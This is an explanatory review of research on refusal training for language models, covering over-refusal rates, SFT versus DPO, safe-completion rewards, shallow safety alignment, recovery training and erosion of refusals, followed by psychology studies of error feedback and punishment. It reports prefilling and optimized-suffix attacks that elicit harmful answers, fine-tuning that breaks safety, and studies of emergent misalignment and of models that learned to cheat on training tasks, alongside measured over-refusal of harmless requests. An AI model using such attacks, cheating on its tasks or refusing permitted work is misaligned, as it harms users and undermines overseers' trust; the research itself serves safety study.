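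Over-refusal also depends on which parameters training changes. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) located a small set of parameters that most affect whether a model refuses. Changing only those parameters, they trained one copy of the model to refuse harmful prompts and another to comply with them. They then added the difference between the two copies to the original model. On prompts about crime, the edited Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.6% of harmful prompts and 2.6% of harmless ones. When they applied the same procedure without first selecting the parameters, the model refused 86.0% of harmful prompts and 15.4% of harmless ones. The selection made much less difference in some of their other tests.

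### Whether corrections teach how and preferences teach when

Trainers commonly run SFT first and preference training second. One explanation for why this works is that the model first learns how to decline from corrections and then learns when to decline from preferences.

This view comes from a study of Hausa, a West African language, in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers translated 10,000 harmful prompts and their answers, corrected 3,000 of the translations by hand, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT and then DPO. A judge model graded the tuned model's responses to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The two scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

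| Training | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 corrected examples | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, all 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

According to the judge, every model, including the one with no extra training, refused every harmful prompt. SFT made the refusals more fluent but caused many false refusals. DPO cut false refusals to 11.0%, but 94 to 95% of the answers to harmful prompts became low quality. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the model how to refuse and DPO taught it when to refuse.

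DPO may instead have undone the SFT. In the table, the model scored almost the same after DPO as it did before any training, and the sample answers also fit this explanation. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the original model rambled about the shop in poor Hausa, the SFT model refused fluently, and the DPO model rambled again. The judge counted rambling as a refusal because it gave no harmful help. When asked about a millet dish, both the original model and the DPO models replied in Chinese.

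The preference pairs all came from harmful prompts, so they could hardly have taught the model when to refuse. Most of the machine-translated pairs compared two safe answers instead of a safe answer and an unsafe one. The SFT examples contained no harmless requests either, which explains the high rate of false refusals after SFT.

The Arabic study is a better test. After SFT on the mixtures, Zbib and colleagues used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals over harmful answers on 10,000 harmful prompts, and helpful answers over refusals on 10,000 harmless ones. They measured the effect of DPO directly in four models.

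| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% to 16.3% | 92.3% to 88.1% | 75.8 to 71.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% to 31.3% | 92.8% to 96.2% | 70.8 to 64.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6% to 17.9% | 92.8% to 86.1% | 70.2 to 68.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6% to 13.7% | 92.4% to 89.5% | 73.8 to 75.8 points |

The gap widened for only one of the four models, by two points. If preferences had taught the models when to refuse, it should have widened for the others too. DPO mostly changed how often the models refused overall, and Llama's refusal rate moved in the opposite direction from the others' even though its pairs also rewarded helpful answers to harmless prompts. The results were also unstable. In an earlier version, where the harmless pairs compared two helpful answers, one Llama run refused 29.5% of harmless prompts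 and another refused 74.8%. The data files for the two runs listed the examples in different orders, but training reshuffled them, so the order may not explain the difference.

Evidence from harmless requests that resemble harmful ones also counts against a strict division of labor between SFT and reinforcement learning. Xue and colleagues found that, with SFT alone, matched examples of this kind taught a model more about when to refuse than general examples did. They then repeated the comparison with reinforcement learning, which should be good at teaching "when" if the theory is right. The model refused 98.5% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard after training with general examples and 57.1% after training with matched ones. Both methods therefore went wrong without closely matched harmless examples and improved with them. Contrastive refinement even reverses the proposed order, by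 training the model to separate harmful from harmless requests before it learns to decline.

A better reason for putting corrections first is that SFT can spare the reinforcement learning stage a long search for good answers to reward, which is partly why Bai and colleagues used it. This applies to any behavior, not just refusal. Preferences may still help with the boundary if the pairs cover both sides of it. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO reduced refusals of harmful requests when both responses in most pairs were refusals. None of these studies tested the order directly by running the same corrections and preferences both ways.

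### Rewarding the answer instead of the decision

All these methods sort requests into those a model should answer and those it should refuse. That works poorly for dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse. It answered in full when a user asked for technical details about igniting a fireworks material from a distance, but refused when the user worded the same request slightly more suspiciously. The model had learned to respond based on the user's apparent intent, which a user can disguise.

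Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge its own answer instead. In the supervised fine-tuning stage, a model reads the relevant safety policy and the request, reasons about the policy, and then answers. It can answer directly, give general guidance without usable detail, or decline with a reason and an alternative. A judge model discards unsafe results. The trained model learns to reproduce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone.

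The reinforcement learning stage then scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and multiplies the scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, even if it is helpful, and a safe refusal gets little if it is useless to the user. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a safe alternative that serves the user's purpose.

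Suppose the novelist's trainer gives the safe scene 0.9 for helpfulness and the blunt refusal 0.1. The table compares this reward with one that treats the request as forbidden, giving 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The last two columns give the average change in each logit after one step on the model's own answers.

| Answer | Safety × helpfulness | Change with this reward | Change if only refusals earn a reward |
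|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful email | 0 × 1 = 0 | −0.070 | −0.025 |
| B: same harm, reworded | 0 × 1 = 0 | −0.042 | −0.015 |
| C: safe and useful scene | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | +0.114 | −0.008 |
| D: blunt refusal | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | −0.002 | +0.048 |

The refusal reward makes both the safe scene and the harmful emails less likely. With the product, the scene gains nearly all the probability the emails lose, and the probability of the refusal hardly changes. A safety score alone would have made both the scene and the refusal more likely, as in the earlier example with a perfect checker.

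Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores can favor a partly unsafe answer over a safe refusal. An answer with a minor violation might score 0.5 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.5, while a perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness of 0.2 would earn only 0.2. The method therefore depends on graders that recognize partial harm and on a policy that defines how much detail is too much. OpenAI changed its policy accordingly, so that answers are judged by whether they would make a harmful act materially easier rather than by whether the user was seeking advice for wrongdoing.

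To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's, and rated a third fewer of its answers clearly unsafe. They judged the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%.

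An automated grader found similar results on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones, although it was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behavior. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose a little on harmless and dual-use requests and by more than a point, on a scale from 1 to 4, on malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious requests comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some harmless ones that resembled dangerous requests, the two models were equally safe and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

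Both models went through SFT and then reinforcement learning, so this experiment compares two definitions of a good answer rather than comparing correction with penalty. It does show that part of the conflict between safety and helpfulness comes from what trainers choose to reward. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the decision to refuse but adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, so that the model explains its refusal and offers an alternative.

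Safe completions also train a model on reasons, since the SFT examples contain reasoning about the policy as well as the answer. But OpenAI's earlier refusal training already taught models to reason about a written policy, so comparing the two methods does not show how much the reasons contribute. Bai and colleagues came closer to isolating that contribution when they had models rewrite harmful answers with and without a critique first. The critiques made small models' rewrites noticeably safer but made little difference for large models, and many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated. They fine-tuned the model only on the rewrites, though, so the test shows whether critiques improve a correction, not whether a model learns the boundary better from seeing the reasons.

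## Whether the lesson holds mid-answer and after further training

In most tests of refusal training, the model writes its answer from the beginning and has had no further training. But in practice, an answer can go wrong halfway through, and developers often keep training a model after it has learned to refuse.

### Why a model may not know how to stop

The novelist's example treated each answer as a single choice, but a real model writes token by token. Suppose the first line of the harmful email has a probability of 0.52, and the model finishes the email 96% of the time once it has written that line. The whole email then has a probability of about 0.50. If training lowers the first number to 0.01 without changing the second, the email's probability falls to about 0.01, and the model would pass an ordinary test. But it is still 96% likely to finish the email after the first line. An attacker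 might supply that line, random sampling will pick it about once in a hundred answers, and a legitimate scene might lead to it when the character sits down to write.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that the safety training of the time largely affected the first few words of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The same model without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when the researchers made every answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", so the opening alone prevented most of them.

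Conversely, when the researchers began the safety-trained model's answers with five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%. Across complete harmful answers, the predictions of the model's two versions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the answers the model is trained on. In SFT, the model imitates refusals that people wrote, and people don't naturally write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model's own answers are scored. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would follow one.

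Training on preference pairs can suppress harmful tokens deep into an answer, but standard DPO does this only weakly. The rejected answer includes the later harmful tokens, but the DPO loss depends on the probability of the whole answer, so a large fall over the first few tokens can be enough to make the loss small. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training had suppressed each token in 200 rejected answers. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a version that trains in stages.

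The model may well recognize the harm while it is writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal activity partway through an answer by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Activity at that marker separated harmful from harmless answers much more clearly than activity at the answer's last token, and the separation grew as the answer went on. If the model does recognize the harm, what it lacks is practice in acting on that recognition.

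### Training the model to turn back

Recovery training provides that practice. It is a kind of correction that keeps the mistake as context. The trainer shows the model a request *x* and the first *k* tokens of a bad answer *h*, then trains it to continue with a good response *r*:

- Ordinary correction: −log π(r | x)
- Recovery training: −log π(r | x, first k tokens of h)

The loss covers only *r*. If it also covered the flawed start, the model would learn to make the mistake before fixing it, much as Enkhbayar's model learned to write a warning followed by vulnerable code.

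In the novelist's case, the model turns back only 4% of the time after it has written the email's first line. One gradient step toward turning back at that point raises the rate to 22%. If each point in the answer had separate logits, an ordinary correction made from the start of the answer would leave the rate at 4%. In a real model, some of the lesson would carry over, but results from Llama-2 suggest that it is often not much.

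Qi and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the training text included none of the harmful answer, and otherwise it included the first 1 to 100 tokens. To protect the model's other abilities, they also trained it on its own original answers to ordinary requests. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

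| Attack | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The table compares the model only with its earlier version, so some of the safety gain could come from the additional refusals rather than the harmful starts. But the largest improvements came on the attacks that most resemble the training, as we would expect if the harmful starts helped.

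*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) combines recovery training with a penalty on the harmful answer. The penalty weakens as that answer becomes less likely than under a reference model. Zhao, Cai and colleagues chose this combination over DPO because DPO's weight shrinks once the refusal has gained probability relative to the harmful answer, so the refusal may never become very likely. In their loss, the push toward the refusal doesn't depend on that relative gain.

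Their experiment, on a Gemma and a Llama model, is the closest of these studies to a matched test of correction and penalty in the middle of an answer. It compared the combination of the two with SFT, a penalty alone and DPO, including versions of these with and without harmful starts. The combination substantially reduced successful attacks, particularly those that begin the model's answer for it.

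### Recovering from bad reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a mistake more room to develop. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made several such models continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning. The share of safe answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 72% to 35%. Starting from safer reasoning raised the smallest model's share from 14% to 51%.

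Their method, RECAP, builds recovery into reinforcement learning:

1. For half of the safety prompts, insert the start of a flawed line of reasoning, 500 words long by default. Harmful requests get reasoning from a model with weak safety training, and harmless requests get reasoning from a model that refuses too much.
2. Let the model continue the reasoning and write an answer.
3. Score the final answer, and update only the tokens that the model wrote itself.

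A model that simply follows the inserted reasoning gets a low score, so it has to change course. Nobody writes the recovery for it.

Peng and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals, and 3,000 mathematics problems. They compared RECAP with SFT and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the same dataset. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where higher is better on every measure.

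| Test | Before | SFT | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 57.8 | 73.5 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same, after flawed reasoning | 45.1 | 57.5 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Safe answers to disguised harmful requests | 24.4 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 81.0 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 83.6 |

The model trained with DAPO was nearly always safe on the ordinary test, but about a fifth of its answers were unsafe when the reasoning began badly. RECAP prevented most of those failures, and it also improved safety on disguised requests, where no reasoning was inserted. It avoided the over-refusal that the other two methods caused in this model. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, RECAP and DAPO tied on XSTest at 96.8, so RECAP's advantage on over-refusal may not be general.

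The recovery held up when the researchers inserted the flawed reasoning again after the model had corrected itself. After three rounds, the Llama model still answered safely 97.4% of the time, compared with 69.7% when trained with DAPO. The source of the flawed reasoning made little difference, since a Qwen model learned about as well from flawed openings written by a small Llama model as from those from its own model family.

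However, the model became less safe when every harmful request in training came with a flawed start than when only some did, because it practiced recovering but never practiced starting well. Starts of 700 words also worked worse than starts of 500. Inserting safe reasoning was worse than inserting nothing, presumably because the model could earn its reward just by continuing it.

Comparing RECAP with DAPO is a good test of the flawed starts, since both use the same kind of reinforcement learning. But it doesn't separate correction from penalty, because RECAP rewards continuations that recover and penalizes those that don't, and either could be responsible for the gain.

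In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) got similar behavior in mathematics with SFT alone. They had a model attempt each of 3,000 problems eight times. They then cut each failed attempt off halfway and had the model continue from that point five times. Continuations that reached the right answer became training examples, with the loss computed only on the new text. The baseline was SFT on correct solutions the model had written from scratch. Each method used 6,000 examples.

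| Model and test | Before | SFT on correct solutions | Reflective Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 34.7 | 37.5 |
| 7B, Minerva | 37.6 | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| 7B, LiveCodeBench | 34.4 | 35.0 | 36.5 |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 45.3 |
| 14B, Minerva | 43.8 | 47.4 | 50.7 |
| 14B, LiveCodeBench | 48.3 | 53.1 | 55.3 |

Recovery did better on all seven tests with both models, by 0.3 to 3.3 points. The trained model also corrected itself more explicitly. In its answers to one set of problems, it wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the baseline.

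Some of the lead may come from the choice of problems. Every recovery example starts from a problem the model had failed at least once, so the recovery data probably contains harder problems than the baseline data does. Also, a failed attempt cut off halfway may not contain a mistake yet, in which case the example teaches ordinary problem solving.

The paper also makes the broader claim that SFT on correct solutions stops helping as the data grows, while recovery training keeps improving results. With 10,000 examples, the 7B model scored 30.0 on AIME 2025 after ordinary SFT and 43.3 after recovery training. But the recovery data included a second round, made from attempts that had failed to recover the first time. Without that round, the score was 33.3, down from 40.0 with 8,000 examples. So recovery training showed a similar decline until harder examples were added.

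In *Reflective Recovery*, training on 4,000 correct solutions and 6,000 recoveries beat training on 10,000 recoveries on four of five tests, though usually by a small margin. This fits RECAP's finding that a model needs training in starting well as much as in recovering from mistakes. Both datasets teach by correction, so the comparison has no bearing on penalties.

### How later training wears refusals away

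Recovery training also offers some protection against later training. Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained model lost less of its safety than the original model when they fine-tuned both on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still break the recovery-trained model's safety. In the original model, six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples had raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the early tokens changed most.

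Further training can make a model refuse harmful requests less often even when the training data isn't harmful. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) measured this effect in ordinary preference training. The researchers made six copies of a partly trained OLMo model with 1 billion parameters and trained each on a different kind of text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. They then gave all six the same SFT, which included examples of refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs. They defined refusal erosion as the refusal rate on harmful requests before DPO minus the rate after it.

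The table shows the erosion, in percentage points, for two of the copies. One finished pretraining on ordinary web text and the other on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses, and critiques or revisions of those responses.

| Harmful requests from | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 |
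| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The losses were large in both copies, although the DPO stage was not meant to change how they handled harmful requests. Both copies also refused less after reinforcement learning on a task unrelated to safety, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 in the safety-text copy, while both learned the arithmetic equally well.

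The two copies had refused about equally often after SFT, so a test at that stage would not have shown which one would keep refusing. The order of the text also mattered. In a separate comparison, two copies were trained on both the safety text and a differently filtered collection of web text, in opposite orders. Average erosion was about 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first.

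This protection shrank from about 9 points to 0.5 when the same amount of safety text followed 4 trillion tokens of pretraining instead of 49 billion, so it might be negligible in a large commercial model. The protected copy also refused more harmless requests, and the two copies' answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as measured by a classifier. Lu and colleagues conclude that the safety text preserved a general tendency to refuse rather than a better sense of when to refuse.

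The study shows that refusals learned by correction can fade under later preference training. Every copy learned to refuse through SFT, so the study can't show whether refusals learned through penalties or preference pairs would have lasted longer.

### Repairs that hold only in some contexts

The same question arises when a trainer tries to undo something bad a model has learned. Dubiński and colleagues, whose work on inoculation prompting showed that harmless prompts can bring misalignment back, also tested simpler repairs. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless chat answers. After all 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The rate was about ten times higher when a system prompt asked for the answer inside a code template, but still only 0.41%.

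The repair mostly worked, but mixing the good and bad examples in a single dataset left far more misalignment. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was below 0.4% on the standard questions. With the code template, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

A second dataset makes the cause easier to see. It contained recipes in which every fish or seafood dish included a poisonous ingredient and no other dish did. After training with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned in ways unrelated to recipes.

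Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples by changing its behavior everywhere or only in contexts similar to those examples. Good examples from other contexts discourage the general change but do little to discourage the narrow one. The recipe data contained no safe fish dishes, so no example contradicted the rule of adding poison to fish.

This is an argument for correcting the original mistakes, because a safe recipe for the same fish dish would directly contradict the rule. The experiments didn't test that, since the chat answers and harmless recipes were additional good data, not corrected versions of the bad answers. In Epifano's repair run, correct medical answers undid the damage from bad medical advice much better than ordinary chat did, which also favors correction.

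Reinforcement learning can leave the same kind of gap. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Safety training with human feedback on chat-like prompts removed the resulting misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents. This kind of training can penalize answers as well as reward them, so penalties don't seem to guarantee that a fix will carry over to new contexts.

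### When the correction teaches length

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, did train on corrections of the same mistakes. They used SFT to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky answers to 6,000 financial questions, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky answers again. At first, correction seemed to work very well. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

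But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the repaired model could become misaligned again. They claim in the abstract that the rapid repair largely disappeared, but the detailed results mainly support the narrower claim that it no longer lasted. The study covers one model and eight test questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

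Even so, it is a reason to test corrections carefully. If the good answers differ from the bad ones in some obvious but irrelevant way, a model may learn that difference, which would make the repair look stronger than it is. The fresh answers in the study by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues showed that preference pairs have the same weakness. Epifano's rewriter kept each medical answer close to its original length, so length is less likely to explain that repair.

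All of this evidence also depends on emergent misalignment, which many models don't show. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of performance on the intended task.

There is less evidence on how long the effect of a penalty lasts. None of these studies of later training taught the same lesson to two copies of a model, one by correction and one by penalty, and then trained both further on the same data. The closest test of a penalty's durability is *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which restrains certain internal features linked to misalignment while the model trains on harmful examples. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued. The paper suggests that the features may have changed their meaning during training, or that the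 chosen set missed some of the routes to misaligned behavior. The test was severe because the model was learning from the harmful examples throughout.

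## What research on human errors and near-misses adds

Psychologists have often compared learners who are given the right answer after a mistake with learners who are told only that they were wrong. Researchers rarely make this comparison with language models. Psychologists have also studied punishment, failure and near-misses. Arguments for correction and for penalties are both based partly on this work, although much of it depends on human memory and motivation.

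### Being told "wrong" and being told the answer

Pashler, Cepeda and colleagues (2005), in *When Does Feedback Facilitate Learning of Words?*, taught 258 volunteers the English meanings of 20 words in Luganda, a language of Uganda. Four groups saw the list twice and then took two tests. For five seconds after each answer, one group saw the correct translation, another saw only "correct" or "incorrect", and a third saw a blank screen. The fourth group moved straight on. A fifth group studied the list but skipped these tests. Everyone took a final test about a week later.

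Only the group that saw the correct translations improved between the first two tests, while the group that saw "correct" or "incorrect" got slightly worse. A week later, seeing the right answer after a mistake had raised recall by 494% compared with no feedback. Seeing the word "incorrect" had no detectable benefit over a blank screen.

Pashler and colleagues compare their result to the way neural networks learn from errors. On this view, a learner adjusts to the difference between the response it was inclined to give and the one it should have given. A correction supplies the right response, which the learner isn't given when it is told only "incorrect".

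Feedback after correct answers made little difference in this experiment, even when people had been unsure. But in *Correcting a Metacognitive Error*, Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2008) found that feedback on general knowledge questions doubled how often people retained correct answers they had given with low confidence.

A more important reply is that the value of being told "incorrect" depends on the kind of question. It leaves countless other possible translations of a Luganda word, but only a few other options on a multiple-choice test. In *Using verification feedback to correct errors made on a multiple-choice test*, Marsh, Lozito and colleagues (2012) gave 48 students 108 multiple-choice questions. The students then answered the same questions without options, half of them minutes later and half two days later. The table shows how many of their original errors they corrected.

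| Options in the original question | No feedback | Told "incorrect" | Shown the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 12% | 36% | 52% |
| Three | 7% | 31% | 57% |
| Four | 5% | 17% | 51% |
| Average | 8% | 28% | 53% |

Hearing "incorrect" clearly helped here, and it helped more when fewer options were left. Only 29 of the students had data for every combination, so the individual figures are rough, but the averages are far apart.

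When a question has only two options, telling students their choice is incorrect reveals the answer. Students who had to choose again picked the right option 96% of the time, yet seeing the answer still led to more corrections later (52% versus 36%). Marsh and colleagues suggest that students remembered both options and could no longer tell which was right. Working out the answer showed no advantage after a delay, although some psychologists had expected one.

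Marsh and colleagues also describe a 1976 classroom study by Hanna, in which the strongest pupils learned most from being told whether they were right or wrong, and the weakest learned most when they kept choosing answers until they found the right one. Similarly, penalizing a language model's wrong solutions in mathematics helped mainly when the model could already solve the problems.

### Confident errors and wrong guesses

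*Errors Committed with High Confidence Are Hypercorrected* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2001) found that people were more likely to correct mistakes they had made with high confidence than those they had made with low confidence. Participants answered general knowledge questions, rated their confidence in each answer, saw the correct answer after each mistake and then took a retest. Butterfield and Metcalfe had expected firmly believed mistakes to be the hardest to correct.

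Confident errors were the easiest to correct. In *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2006), people gave the right answer at retest after 87% of high-confidence errors and 61% of low-confidence ones. These averages come from the 23 participants who made errors at every level of confidence.

People could still produce their old mistakes at retest, but they had learned to reject them. They wrote down three possible answers and starred the one they thought was right. Their original error appeared among the three 77% of the time if they had been confident in it, and 51% of the time if they had not. When the error and the correct answer both appeared, people nearly always starred the correct one.

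The 2006 paper tests whether surprise draws attention to the correction. Participants had to respond to tones while they read the feedback. They missed more tones after confident errors, and at retest they did better on the questions where they had missed a tone. This suggests that the feedback had captured their attention.

But people also tend to make confident errors on subjects they know well, so the right answer may already be familiar. Butterfield and Metcalfe used the general difficulty of each question as a rough measure of familiarity. Controlling for difficulty explained part of the effect, but a small correlation between confidence and correction remained. Pashler and colleagues saw a trend in the same direction with their Luganda words, but it wasn't statistically significant.

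A wrong guess can help people learn even when they have no chance of being right. In *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning*, Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009) asked people questions about invented facts, such as which treaty ended the "Calumet War". In other experiments, people saw a word such as "whale" and had to guess a loosely related word, here "mammal". The researchers excluded the few correct guesses. People who guessed wrongly before seeing the answer remembered it better than people who had read the question and answer together.

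Later experiments narrowed the claim. Grimaldi and Karpicke (2012) found the benefit with related words but not with unrelated ones. They proposed that a guess brings related ideas to mind, which helps only if the right answer is among them or close to them. In *When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study*, Hays, Kornell and Bjork (2012) found that a failed guess helped when the answer followed immediately but generally not when it came later. Potts and Shanks (2014) reported that guessing also helped people learn words they had never seen before, which counts against the idea that related knowledge is essential.

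### The case for avoiding errors

For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that learners should make as few mistakes as possible. B. F. Skinner and Albert Bandura, for instance, believed that making an error would entrench it. In 1963, Herbert Terrace showed that pigeons could learn to peck a red light and ignore a green one with almost no errors. He did this by making the green light so dim and brief at first that they didn't peck it. Pigeons shown the green light at full strength from the start made many errors and became agitated.

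In her 2017 review, *Learning from Errors*, Janet Metcalfe argues against avoiding errors as a general rule. She draws on the experiments on confident errors and failed guesses, and concludes that mistakes usually help people learn as long as corrective feedback follows. She also contrasts Japanese mathematics lessons, in which pupils struggle with a problem and discuss their wrong attempts, with American lessons that steer pupils toward the correct procedure. The classroom comparison is weaker evidence, because schools in the two countries differ in many other ways. Metcalfe and colleagues (2024) again found little support for the fear that making errors entrenches them, as long as learners receive corrections.

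Errors can, however, hinder learning in people with severe amnesia. In 1994, Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson taught such patients lists of words, either by letting them guess first or by giving them each word at once. The patients learned more when they didn't guess. A wrong guess left a trace that made them likely to repeat it, but they couldn't remember the correction well enough to reject it. In *Unraveling the benefits of experiencing errors during learning*, Mera, Rodríguez and Marin-Garcia accept that errors can help healthy learners when correction follows, but they note that researchers know little about when and how this happens.

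### Punishment that fades

The classic evidence against punishment comes from William Estes's *An Experimental Study of Punishment* (1944). Estes trained rats to press a lever for food and then stopped the food. During the first part of this unrewarded stage, he also gave some of the rats electric shocks for pressing. The shocks sharply reduced pressing, but after mild punishment the rats started again and eventually made about as many unrewarded presses as rats that had never been shocked, so the punishment had suppressed the habit without removing it. Shocks given regardless of what the rat was doing had a similar effect, so Estes thought much of the suppression came from general fear.

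Later experiments showed that the fading depended on how strong the punishment was. In 1967, Erling Boe and Russell Church gave rats a short period of shocks near the start of the stage without food. Strong shocks reduced total pressing over the following days, and the rats never made up the difference. In a finding directly relevant to correction, Nathan Azrin and William Holz's 1966 review reported that punishment suppressed behavior much more effectively when the animal had another, unpunished way to get the same reward.

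People, too, seem to respond unequally to positive and negative feedback. Edward Thorndike wrote in 1931 that hearing "right" strengthens a response more than hearing "wrong" weakens it. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019) revived the idea in *Not Learning From Failure*, using a task in which "wrong" tells learners all they need to know. Participants saw two symbols from an invented script and guessed which one stood for an animal. The researchers told some participants that all their guesses were right and others that all were wrong. In a second round, they reversed the questions, asking, for example, which symbol stood for a non-living object.

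Participants chose between only two options, so success and failure feedback both revealed the answer. Yet they did worse after failure feedback, by 0.51 to 0.72 standard deviations in the main comparisons. They learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach conclude that people stop paying attention when they fail because failure threatens their self-image.

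Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, repeated the task in two experiments with 260 people each. They described the payment differently in one experiment and added the correct answer to the feedback in the other. The table gives average scores in the second round, where guessing would score 50%.

| Condition | After failure | After success |
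|---|---|---|
| Earn money for right answers | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| Lose money for wrong answers | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Told only right or wrong | 61.6% | 86.2% |
| Also shown the correct answer | 74.8% | 84.9% |

The actual payments were the same in the first two rows. Describing them as losses narrowed the gap, partly because people did worse after success. Showing the correct answer reduced the gap from 25 points to 10. The remaining gap fell just short of statistical significance, although the abstract describes the effect as gone. The test of whether corrections changed the gap was also inconclusive (p = 0.084) and became significant only after adjustment for two personality measures.

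*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* criticizes the task itself, because people who learn nothing may still try to answer consistently. Someone who still believes that the first symbol is the animal will choose the second as the non-living object, which is scored as correct only if the original guess was right.

Suppose people in both groups learned from 48% of the feedback and otherwise gave the answer consistent with their earlier one 74% of the time. The success group would score 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.74, or about 86%, and the failure group 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.26, or about 62%. Keith and colleagues observed those same scores without corrections, so this bias could produce the entire gap even if both groups learned equally. The commentary's own experiment reproduced the effect without giving any feedback. The bias might also explain the results with other people's failures, because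 an observer has no earlier answer to be consistent with.

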